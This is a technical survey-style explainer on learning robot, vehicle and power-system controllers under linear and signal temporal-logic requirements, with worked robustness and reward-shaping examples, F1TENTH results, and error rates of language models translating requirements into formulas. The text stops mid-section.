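# Learning controllers for robots, vehicles and power systems under temporal-logic requirements: case studies

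## Learned controllers, unknown dynamics and temporal-logic requirements

In a cyber-physical system, such as a warehouse robot, a ship with an autopilot or a power grid, software reads sensors and drives physical equipment. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, describes the behaviour of such a system through the signals that its sensors and actuators process. The controller is the part of the software that turns readings into commands, and engineers usually derive it from the machine's equations of motion. When those equations are missing or unreliable, they can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts the controller to raise the scores.

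Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what a machine must do over time, which is clumsy to express with scores. In these languages, a requirement such as "never touch a wall" or "reach the charger within a minute" has one exact meaning. Pnueli proposed the best-known member, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced a version for measured physical quantities. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the combination of temporal logic and reinforcement learning to a 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues.

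Much of the research on safe learning deals only with things that must never happen. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that real robots usually also have things they must do, such as recharge periodically or visit a place within a time limit. A small wheeled robot that must reach a charger and never touch a wall has both kinds of requirement.

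### The learning loop

The robot's state is its position, heading and speed, and an action is a pair of wheel speeds. The learned controller, called a policy, is a function from observations to actions, usually a neural network. Many times a second, the policy chooses an action based on the latest observation, the robot moves, and a reward function returns a number that depends on the state and the action. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of an episode, in simulation or on hardware. The sequence of states recorded during a rollout is its trajectory.

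Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as the discounted sum of rewards, which is the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If docking at the charger gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95, docking after 10 steps adds about 0.60 to the return and docking after 20 steps adds about 0.36, so training favors policies that dock sooner.

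The learned policy may hurry too much. Suppose the 10-step route scrapes a wall at step 5, the 20-step route stays clear, and touching a wall carries a penalty of 0.2. The scraping route then has a return of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the clear route, so even a perfect learning algorithm will produce a policy that hits the wall. A larger penalty fixes this case, but someone has to find the right size. If every movement carries some risk of contact, a very large penalty can make standing still the best policy.

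The robot seldom observes its full state, so the policy works from whatever the sensors deliver. A range sensor, for example, gives noisy distances but no map position. Learning also begins with random actions, some of them possibly unsafe, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. A robot that learns from scratch in a real room will hit walls, which is one reason to train in simulation.

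### What "unknown dynamics" can mean

A machine's dynamics are the rule x⁺ = f(x, u), which gives its next state x⁺ from its present state x and action u. "Unknown dynamics" can refer to three different situations, which support very different conclusions.

The learning algorithm may have no model at all. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026), the dynamics f are unknown to the algorithm, which receives only samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The test cases were a wheeled robot, a pole balanced on a cart and a spacecraft, all simulated from published equations. The experimenters therefore knew the dynamics, and the results concern machines that obey those equations.

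In other cases there is a simulator, but its parameters are wrong. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can drift as a machine ages. Aljalbout and colleagues list overshooting and undershooting as the typical symptoms of wrong parameters. Our robot might learn to brake 20 cm from the wall on simulated carpet and then slide into it on tiles. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's expected return between the two. A policy that tolerates differences between the environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. But because the performance gap measures average return, a small one does not guarantee that the robot touches walls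 as rarely as it did in simulation.

The remaining case is a known model plus a disturbance. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as the sum of a known nominal part and an uncertain part. If the engineer can bound the uncertain part, for instance by assuming that wheel slip never shifts the robot more than 2 cm per step, the controller can allow for the worst case at every step. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the trade-off in choosing this bound: a tighter bound leaves the robot more room to move and learn, but the bound must be wide enough to contain the actual disturbance. A wide bound reduces performance. For example, a robot that allows for 30 cm of slip may never enter the corridor where its charger is.

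When no bound is known, a controller can still be designed from a learned model. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) learns the unknown dynamics from data. Because the learned model is uncertain, the paper states safety as a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with at least a chosen probability.

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. A bound on the disturbance can support such a guarantee, but without a model nothing limits where the next step may lead, so the evidence has to come from rollouts.

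### Four operators and two logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on sequences of events. Its basic statements, such as "at the charger" or "touching a wall", are each true or false at every step. Ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine these statements, and four temporal operators specify when they hold.

| Operator | Usual symbols | Holds at a step if | Example |
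|---|---|---|---|
| always | □ or G | the condition is true now and at every later step | always not touching a wall |
| eventually | ◇ or F | the condition is true now or at some later step | eventually at the charger |
| until | U | the second condition becomes true at some point, and the first is true up to then | brush raised until at the charger |
| next | ○ or X | the condition is true at the following step | after a bump, motors off at the next step |

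The robot's whole task is "always not touching a wall, and eventually at the charger".

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses requirements on measured quantities over time intervals. It uses inequalities such as "wall distance at least 0.2 m" in place of bare facts, and its operators carry time windows. For example, always[0,60] means throughout the next minute, and eventually[0,60] means at some moment within it. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) explains that STL has no "next" operator because in continuous time no moment comes directly after the present one. A typical engineering requirement from Maler and Ničković's later work is that a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

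Requirements also divide into safety requirements, which forbid something, and liveness requirements, which call for something to happen eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise using the finite beginnings of runs. A run that breaks a safety requirement has an identifiable moment, such as a robot's contact with a wall, after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness requirement has no such moment, since the required event may still happen. For example, a robot that has wandered for an hour has not yet broken "eventually at the charger". *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) describes the same distinction in terms of evidence. A finite recording can show the violation of a safety requirement, such as a voltage going over its limit, while only an infinite one can show the violation of a liveness requirement.

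Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety differs from everyday use when a requirement has a deadline. Under their definition, "reach the charger within 60 seconds" is a safety requirement, because a robot that has not arrived by second 60 can no longer satisfy it. This label doesn't make the task easier. A robot can avoid walls by standing still, but it has to move to reach the charger in time. An "until" requirement has both a safety part and a liveness part, since the first condition must hold until the second becomes true, and the second must eventually become true. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement can be split in this way.

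Real rollouts are finite, so the logic needs a convention for evaluating them. Bartocci and colleagues adopt one that counts "eventually" as false if the event has not occurred by the end of the recording, and "always" as true if nothing has violated it by then. A one-minute rollout that passes "always not touching a wall" therefore shows only that there was no contact during that minute.

### Robustness, worked by hand

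A true-or-false verdict treats a robot that clears the wall by a metre and one that clears it by a millimetre alike. Robustness is a number that gives the margin: positive if the trajectory satisfies the STL formula, negative if it violates it. Jagabathula and colleagues take their definition from Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The calculation starts with the inequalities and works outwards:

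- For "d is at least c", the robustness is d − c.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of the two values, and "or" the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" the maximum.
- For "until", consider each moment in the window. Take the smaller of two numbers: the second condition's value at that moment, and the lowest value of the first condition before it. The largest result over all the moments is the robustness.

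Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.20 m from the wall for four seconds and get within 0.30 m of the charger during those four seconds. It records one reading per second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall (m) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wall distance − 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Distance to charger (m) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
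| 0.30 − charger distance | −1.70 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The "always" part is the minimum of the wall margins, 0.05. The "eventually" part is the maximum of the charger margins, 0.20. Joining them with "and" gives the smaller number, so the trajectory satisfies the requirement with robustness 0.05. The formula "keep clear of the wall until at the charger" also has robustness 0.05, because the charger margin is positive only at second 4, where it is 0.20, and the lowest wall margin before then is 0.05. If the reading at second 2 had been 0.12 m, the robustness of the whole task would have been −0.08, even if the robot reached the charger.

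Bartocci and colleagues state that if a signal satisfies a formula, every other signal that stays closer to it than the robustness value, at every moment, satisfies the formula too. An error of under 5 cm in the robot's range sensor therefore could not have changed the verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) works the idea out for a closely related logic. It shows two signals that meet the rule "after dropping below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably, but the other barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. The paper also proves that the min-and-max calculation never overstates the disturbance a signal would tolerate, though it can understate it.

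The minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that stayed 0.25 m from the wall for all four seconds would get the same 0.05 for the "always" part as one that came that close once. The table also doesn't show what happens between readings. If the robot can drive at 1 m/s, it could touch the wall and back away between seconds 2 and 3. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which sampled readings are enough to determine whether the continuous signal meets the requirement. The main condition is that the signal cannot change by more than the computed margin between two samples, which does not hold here.

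### Why an ordinary reward cannot express "first A, then B"

Suppose a robot must pass an inspection point, A, before it docks at the charger, B. This task is non-Markovian, meaning that success depends on the robot's history as well as its present state. For example, two rollouts may reach the same spot in front of the charger at the same speed when only one has passed A. Driving forward should earn the reward in that rollout alone, but a reward that depends only on the present state and action would be the same in both. Separate rewards for A and B do not solve the problem, because the robot can collect them in the wrong order or keep returning to A.

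One remedy is to add memory to the state. Here, a single extra bit, "A visited", is enough to make an ordinary reward work again. Researchers generate this memory from the formula with an automaton, a finite set of states that records progress through the task. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the limits of one such automaton. It can give different rewards for the same movement after different histories, provided that a finite set of patterns tells those histories apart. It cannot count without limit how often the robot has visited a place. STL's time windows need a different kind of memory. Jagabathula and colleagues append a clock to the state. An earlier method by Aksaray and colleagues (2016) stores a fixed number of past states, which becomes computationally demanding as the window grows.

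The other remedy is to let the rollout finish and score the whole trajectory, for example by its robustness. Li and colleagues did this in 2017, according to Manganaris and colleagues. This removes the need for a step-by-step reward, but the policy may still need memory. A policy whose only input is the robot's current position must treat the robot the same way whether or not it has visited A, however well the scoring works. Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines a policy as a function of the whole run so far.

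### What a study can claim

Papers in this field often describe their controllers as satisfying a specification. The evidence behind those words varies a great deal, roughly in this order of strength:

1. The policy earns a high average reward. The wall-scraping robot above does too.
2. A few example trajectories satisfy the formula. This shows that the policy can succeed, and leaves open how often it does.
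3. The study measures a satisfaction rate, the share of rollouts whose trajectory satisfies the whole formula. Much depends on the number of rollouts, the choice of starting states, and whether the runs took place in simulation or on hardware.
4. A statistical bound turns such a count into a statement about the true probability of success, at a stated level of confidence, for conditions like those of the test.
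5. A proof covers every behaviour that its assumptions allow. If the real disturbance exceeds the assumed one, the proof no longer applies to the machine.

Brunke and colleagues grade safety itself in a similar way, by whether a method only encourages the robot to respect a constraint, ensures with a given probability that it does, or guarantees it. A search for failures that finds none does not fit neatly into any of these levels. It can be a harder test than random rollouts, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee correctness.

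A single paper can make several kinds of claims. Yüksel and colleagues make the strongest kind, presenting a method meant to ensure that STL tasks hold throughout learning, and demonstrate it in simulations. Jagabathula and colleagues construct a tube, a region of permitted states that moves with time, and prove that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. Whether the trained policy keeps the machine inside the tube has to be tested empirically. In their cart-pole simulation, the cart strayed slightly outside the tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it was due in a target zone. They report that the run still satisfied the formula, which is possible because leaving the tube does not necessarily violate it. But the proof does not cover such a run, and they leave hard guarantees to future work.

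Learning from samples alone also has a theoretical limit. Bansal values a policy by the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and reports that for safety requirements no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal policies after a number of failed attempts computed in advance from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Such algorithms do exist for discounted rewards. Safety requirements are harder because whether something never happens can depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose a parked robot never slips into the wall on one floor, but slips with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step on another. If it stays parked forever, it is perfectly safe on the first floor but will certainly hit the wall eventually on the second. Yet about nine times in ten, a thousand steps on the second floor would include no slip, so the data would look the same as data from the first. Knowing in advance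 how small a nonzero slip probability can be would tell the learner how much data to collect, but this requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

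## Writing the requirements down and ordering them

Proofs and satisfaction rates apply only to the formula, so they are worth little if the formula doesn't match what the engineer wants. To write the formula, the engineer has to choose a logic, set time windows and thresholds, pick signals that the machine can measure, and decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict.

### From a sentence to a formula

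LTL is enough for "never touch a wall, and finish a lap". Numbers with deadlines call for STL. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESTL*, give an example from a car's transmission: for the next 21 time units, whenever the velocity exceeds 40, the engine speed must drop below 2,500 rpm within four time units. Their formula is

always[0,21] (velocity > 40 → eventually[1,4] (RPM < 2500)),

where the arrow means "implies". A recording has to last 25 time units to settle this formula, because a trigger at time 21 gives the controller until time 25. The inner window also opens at 1, so a low reading at the moment of the trigger does not count. The English sentence leaves that point open, but the formula cannot.

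Translating everyday wording into logic involves other decisions. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, convert "half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" into 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second before introducing any logic. They also distinguish being above a threshold from crossing it. "If the current surges past 75 amperes" could mean either. If the current is already at 80 amperes when the recording starts and stays there, it never crosses 75, so a rule triggered by the crossing would never take effect.

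Engineers usually set thresholds by hand, though some studies of legged robots fit them to an expert's gait. Mistakes are easy to make. Ye and colleagues found one in their own test data, where a robot arm had to stay within 5 cm of a target point but the reference formula specified a box extending only 5 mm to each side.

### Seven requirements for a model car

F1TENTH is a platform for racing autonomous one-tenth-scale cars. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) trained one of these cars to drive around a walled track under seven requirements. The hand-set thresholds below come from the appendix of their 2021 paper, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, which presented a first version of the method.

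| | Requirement | Class | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never hit a wall | safety | ensure wall distance > 0 |
| 2 | Complete a lap in bounded time | target | achieve lap progress = 1 |
| 3 | Drive near the centre of the track | comfort | encourage distance to centreline ≤ a set limit |
| 4 | Keep above a minimum speed | comfort | encourage speed ≥ 2.0 m/s |
| 5 | Keep below a maximum speed | comfort | encourage speed ≤ 3.5 m/s |
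| 6 | Steer gently | comfort | encourage steering ≤ 0.1 (normalized) |
| 7 | Change commands smoothly | comfort | encourage change in command ≤ 0.25 (normalized) |

The verbs form a small specification language. "Ensure" means that a condition always holds, and "achieve" means that it eventually holds. "Conquer" means that the condition becomes true at some point and stays true until the end of the episode. "Encourage" counts as true whatever the car does, and the study only measures how often its condition holds. The language has no time windows, so the episode's length limit sets the "bounded time" for the lap.

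Safety takes priority over the target, and the target takes priority over comfort. Berducci and colleagues argue that a crash invalidates the whole episode and that completing the lap is the point of the task, so the five comfort requirements should rank below both. These five are not ranked among themselves. A task can have only one target, so the language cannot express "first A, then B".

### A reward that follows the order

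Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state. The safety score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores are 1 when the condition holds and fall in a straight line to 0 at the worst possible violation. The method then weights each score by the scores of all the more important requirements and adds up the results. With r₁ to r₇ for the seven scores, the total, called the potential, is

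Ψ = r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂(r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆ + r₇).

Suppose the car is halfway around the track and entering a bend at 1.6 m/s with its steering at 0.55. Standstill counts as the worst violation of the minimum speed, and a steering value of 1 counts as the worst violation of gentle steering. The table compares this state with an otherwise identical one in which the car is touching the wall.

| Score | Clear of the wall | Touching the wall |
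|---|---|---|
| r₁, wall | 1 | 0 |
| r₂, lap progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r₃, centre of track | 1 | 1 |
| r₄, minimum speed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| r₅, maximum speed | 1 | 1 |
| r₆, steering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r₇, smooth commands | 1 | 1 |
| **Potential Ψ** | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.3 = **3.65** | **0** |

At each step the car receives a base reward, which is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, plus the change in potential. Driving another hundredth of the lap in the same way gives a reward of 0.053, and hitting the wall gives a reward of −3.65. The base reward alone would give the learner no feedback until the car happened to finish a lap.

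The potential ranks safety strictly first, since any state clear of the wall scores at least 1 and any state touching it scores 0. It ranks the target above comfort less strictly. A car halfway around the lap with perfect comfort has a potential of 4.0, which is higher than the 3.4 of a car that has covered 60% of the lap with a comfort total of 3.

Adding rewards can change which policy is best, as happened with the wall-scraping robot. Rewarding changes in potential doesn't. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so a car can't collect extra reward by driving back and forth. Berducci and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same using each action's value, the return the car can expect after taking it. The shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Ψ of that state, so the best action remains the best.

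This argument holds only if the potential has the same final value however the episode ends, which is usually ensured by counting it as zero once the episode is over. The published proof does not state this condition, but it matters here. Suppose our car can either park halfway around or attempt the rest of the lap, with a 30% chance of finishing and a 70% chance of crashing. The base reward favors the attempt, which has an expected value of 0.3, over parking, which has a value of 0. A parked car scores 0 for minimum speed, which lowers its potential from 3.65 to 3.25. If the final potential counts, parking is still worth 3.25, more than the attempt, which is worth at most 0.3 × (1 + 7) = 2.4.

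The proof also assumes no discounting, but the 2021 appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99 for training. With that factor, the changes no longer cancel exactly, and roughly a hundredth of the potential remains in the return at every step. This may be useful in practice, because if the shaping left the best policy unchanged, the comfort requirements could speed up learning but couldn't make a smooth lap worth more than a jerky one.

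### Results in simulation and on the real car

Rewards built in different ways have different scales, so the study compares policies with a separate assessment score. An episode gets 1 point if it meets every safety requirement, 0.5 if it meets the target, and up to 0.25 for the average share of time that the comfort conditions hold. An unsafe episode gets at most 0.75, so a score of at least 1.0 means the episode was safe. A safe episode that misses the target gets at most 1.25, so a score of at least 1.5 means the episode met the whole task. Because "encourage" always counts as true, a car can meet the whole task while breaking every comfort limit throughout.

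These thresholds apply to single episodes, not to averages. Six episodes at 1.75 and one unsafe episode at 0 also average 1.5. The success rates are easier to interpret. Berducci and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and reward, and ran each policy 50 times in simulation. For three of their eight tasks, the table gives the percentage of runs that were safe, followed by the percentage that were both safe and complete.

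| Reward | Driving alone | Following another car | Two-legged walker, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical potential | 97 / 73 | 100 / 99 | 85 / 85 |
| Designed by experts | 74 / 74 | 97 / 97 | 84 / 29 |
| Sum with equal weights | 99 / 69 | 74 / 73 | 7 / 3 |
| Sum with weights halved per class | 96 / 75 | 82 / 81 | 6 / 3 |
| Robustness of the whole episode | 38 / 32 | 94 / 12 | 98 / 0 |
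| Robustness over a sliding window | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 55 / 0 |

On the driving task, with its seven requirements, a plain weighted sum did about as well as the hierarchical reward, and at least a quarter of the runs failed with every method. About 24% of the runs with the hierarchical reward were safe but never completed the lap. The hierarchical reward had an advantage in the other two tasks, especially with the walker. On a simulated humanoid, however, the experts' reward produced safe and complete runs 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the hierarchical reward.

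Choosing the weights in a weighted sum by hand is also risky. On a four-legged robot, 73% of runs were safe and complete with equal weights, but only 7% were when each class had half the weight of the class above it, even though the halved weights follow the intended order of importance. The hierarchical method avoids choosing weights, but someone still has to set the thresholds and the worst-case values.

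The team then ran the driving policies on a real car. The car measured distances with a LiDAR, a laser scanner with a 270° view, and estimated its speed from the motor controller. An onboard computer ran the policy 10 times a second, so at 3.5 m/s the car travelled 35 cm between decisions. To prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the car, the team varied the simulator's parameters during training. In 2021, Berducci and colleagues gave mass, sensor noise and actuator gains as examples of these parameters. The journal version lists the steering and velocity gains, the top speed and the noise in the speed reading, but not mass.

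The hardware evidence is a picture of one complete lap and a video of the car driving alone and following another car. Berducci and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the number of collisions or the success rate. The solo lap was on one of the two training tracks, which is 21 metres long, so it doesn't test the policy on a new layout.

The signals also differed between simulation and the real car. In simulation, software computed the wall distance, the distance to the centreline and the lap progress from the simulator's exact state. On the real car, the policy received only laser distances, a speed estimate and its own recent commands. Checking requirements 2 and 3 there would require locating the car on a map throughout the run, and the study reports no such measurements.

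### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

In the walker task, the policies trained on whole-episode robustness were safe in 98% of runs but never finished. A policy can often stay safe by doing almost nothing. Berducci and colleagues report that policies trained on robustness either rushed unsafely toward the target or were so cautious that they never completed the task.

A rule of the form "if this happens, do that" holds automatically when the trigger never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that must cross a frozen lake, avoid the holes and, if it ever steps on a square marked "act", later visit one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, one visiting both squares and the other avoiding "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the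 first shows that the agent can carry out the reset.

Bacchiani tests whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The rule then becomes "never step on act". The second route still passes, so its success did not depend on the reset clause. The first route fails, so its visit to "reset" mattered. The share of successful runs that did not depend on the clause measures how vacuous a policy's success is. Bacchiani also computes the lowest share that any comparably successful policy could reach, which distinguishes agents that avoid the trigger from environments where it rarely occurs.

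A similar check for STL works on recorded signals. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) replaces a rule such as "every request gets an acknowledgement within 10 seconds" with the claim that no request ever occurs. Any signal that satisfies this claim satisfies the original rule vacuously.

A satisfaction rate for a conditional rule is much more informative alongside a count of how often the trigger occurred, because a thousand runs without an emergency don't show whether the car would brake in time. A vacuous pass isn't necessarily a fault, since the best driver may never need the emergency brake.

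Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the two policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. The weaker and stronger objectives can share perfect solutions, in which case any difference between the policies may only reflect how the learner chose among equally good ones.

### Conflicts and masking

The seven driving requirements can conflict. A car that always stays above its minimum speed and never steers past its comfortable angle can only take gentle bends, so it will hit the wall on a track with a sharper one. Ordering the requirements resolves the conflict by letting the car slow down or steer harder. When the rules come from outside, as with the collision regulations for ships, the engineer has less freedom to decide which requirements take priority.

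The order does not rank requirements within a class. Berducci and colleagues retrained their policies without the comfort requirements to see what those requirements contributed. The table shows the average share of time each condition held when the car drove alone.

| Comfort condition | With comfort requirements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Above minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
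| Below maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |

Four conditions improved, but the car spent less than half its time above the minimum speed. The car-following task had a similar trade-off between its two distance limits, with satisfaction of one rising from 61% to 90% while the other fell from 85% to 55%. The study describes the effect of the comfort requirements as positive in all tasks, which is fair overall but not for the two conditions that got worse. If the minimum speed matters more than smooth commands, the specification doesn't express that. The success rate doesn't reflect the shortfall either, because an "encourage" requirement can't fail.

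When requirements are combined with "and", the robustness of the combination is the minimum of the individual margins, so the worst margin masks the rest. For the car entering the bend, the margin is −0.5 for lap progress (0.5 − 1), −0.45 for steering (0.1 − 0.55) and −0.4 for minimum speed (1.6 − 2.0). The minimum would stay at −0.5 even if the car straightened its steering completely, so the learner would get no credit for the correction. The same correction raises the hierarchical potential by 0.25. The minimum also compares a fraction of a lap with metres per second, so a change of units could change which requirement dominates. Berducci and colleagues say that masking can persist even after suitable scaling.

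Berducci and colleagues give masking as one reason why the two robustness-based rewards did so badly, but the comparison can't show how much of the failure it explains. The whole-episode reward also arrives only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned it. The sliding-window method was designed to ease both problems, yet it did worse than the whole-episode reward when the car drove alone. They also had to reimplement the rival methods, and they acknowledge that this makes full reproduction difficult.

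### Letting a language model write the formula

Few engineers know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate plain-language requirements into formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. Checking the syntax isn't enough, because a syntactically valid formula can still mean something the user didn't intend.

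Ye and colleagues trained a small model to translate requirements into STL, gave it tools for converting units and durations, and compared it with larger commercial models. Their two test sets are DeepSTL, which consists of sentences generated from a grammar, and STL-Bench, which they built around engineering signals and calculations. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas. The requirements are in English, but the last set also includes Chinese.

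| Test | Specially trained model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL, automatic matching | 81 | 66 | 52 |
| STL-Bench, automatic matching | 51 | 26 | 22 |
| STL-Bench, 100 cases judged by people | 53 | 53 | not tested |
| About 200 requirements written by hand | 54 | 53 | not tested |

For DeepSTL, the specially trained model was a simpler version without the tools. On STL-Bench, people accepted about twice as many of Claude's formulas as the automatic matching did, because the matching rejects harmless differences such as "rotational speed" for "rpm". People still judged close to half of the formulas wrong. Fang and colleagues report similar accuracy for their own trained translator, which got 68% right on one data set and 60% on DeepSTL. They also give examples of errors from a simpler model. For example, it translated "remains below 0.3" with "eventually" instead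 of "always", and it left out a braking rule's condition that the car is in reverse.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 20 worked examples in its prompt, and it still got between 42% and 55% of STL formulas wrong, depending on their complexity. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this benchmark got only about 2% wrong, but that rate may not carry over to requirements written in a different style. Some errors are unavoidable because 114 of the benchmark's instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas.

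Wang and colleagues address this problem by letting the translator abstain. Their system translates each instruction five times and checks whether the results agree, then turns the formula back into English and compares it with the original. It withholds the formula if the combined score is poor. Agreement alone is weak evidence that a translation is correct, because 37.5% of the consistent translations were still wrong. With the permitted error set at 10%, the system accepted about 35% of the STL instructions. The 10% is measured over all instructions, including those the system declined, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

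Results for LTL are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 got at least half of the LTL formulas wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and checked all 450 resulting formulas by hand. The models' first-try success rates ranged from 63% to 83%. They correctly translated one short requirement, that manual override is allowed except under two named conditions, only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula permitted override when neither condition holds but didn't forbid it when one does, so a system that wrongly permits override in that case would satisfy it.

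Newer models have since replaced the ones tested here, and error rates may have fallen. The kinds of error are still useful to know, because some make a formula too easy to satisfy, and training and testing against it would then both look successful. In an example from Ye and colleagues, an antenna's pitch must stay under 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds, and whenever it exceeds 0.8 degrees it must fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. Their model put the recovery rule outside the "always", so the rule applied only at time 0. A pitch that starts at 0, climbs to 1.0 degrees and stays there breaks the requirement but satisfies the model's formula. An engineer can catch such mistakes before training by running the formula on a few invented signals that should pass and a few that should fail. Ye and colleagues recommend their translator only for drafting, with experts reviewing each formula before use.

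## Training with an automaton that tracks progress

Once the formula expresses the right requirement, the learner needs a reward that matches it. For "first A, then B", this requires one extra bit of memory to record whether A has been visited. For longer formulas, a program can generate the memory.

### From formula to automaton

Take a wheeled robot that must reach A, then B, and never touch the wall. In LTL, this is

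eventually (A and eventually B), and always not wall.

Programs such as Spot translate a formula like this into an automaton. The one for this task has four states. The table shows where each state leads, assuming that A and B don't overlap and that touching the wall overrides everything else. Anywhere else in the room, the automaton stays in the same state.

| State | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot touching the wall |
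|---|---|---|---|
| start | → A done | start | → failed |
| A done | A done | → finished | → failed |
| finished | finished | finished | → failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

A robot that passes B, then A, then B again takes the automaton from "start" to "A done" to "finished". The first visit to B has no effect. If the robot must not enter B before visiting A, the engineer adds "not B until A", and an early visit to B then leads to "failed". *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) calls the permissive version a soft order and the strict one a hard order.

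"Finished" is the accepting state. A run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, which here means reaching "finished" and never touching the wall afterwards. The same rule covers patrols, where the robot must visit A and B again and again. The automaton then returns to "start" after each round, so a run visits an accepting state infinitely often only if the robot never stops patrolling. "Failed" is a trap state, with no path to an accepting state.

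### The product of robot state and automaton state

The learner now works with a combined state, such as "2 m from the wall, facing north, A done". The set of all such combinations is the product of the robot's states and the automaton's states. Each time step has five parts:

1. The policy reads the combined state and chooses wheel speeds.
2. The robot moves according to its unknown dynamics.
3. A labelling function determines which statements ("at A", "at B", "touching the wall") are now true.
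4. The automaton follows the matching transition.
5. The learner receives a reward that depends on the automaton's state.

Because the combined state includes the robot's progress, an ordinary reward is enough again, and the policy needs no other memory.

The automaton is fully known and only the robot's movement is unknown, so the learner can use one recorded movement to train for several automaton states. For example, a robot that drives onto B before A is done gets no reward. The same movement would have finished the task from the state "A done", so the learner can store that hypothetical version too. Researchers call this counterfactual experience.

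The product has more states than the original problem. A room of 144 grid cells and a four-state automaton give 576 combinations, and automata grow quickly as the formula grows. The product also relies on the labelling function being correct. If a real robot's software wrongly reports that it is at A, the automaton moves to its next state and the robot heads for B without having visited A.

Some formulas need an additional mechanism, such as one that requires the robot to eventually park at the charger and stay there forever. A finite run can't show whether the robot has parked for good. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton with optional jumps and gives the policy an extra action that triggers a jump. After the jump, the robot must stay at the charger. If it leaves, that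 run can no longer succeed, but the learner can time the jump better in the next episode.

### Paying for accepting states

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 − γ_B at every step in an accepting state and 0 at all other steps. They discount by γ_B in accepting states and by γ, which is much closer to 1, elsewhere.

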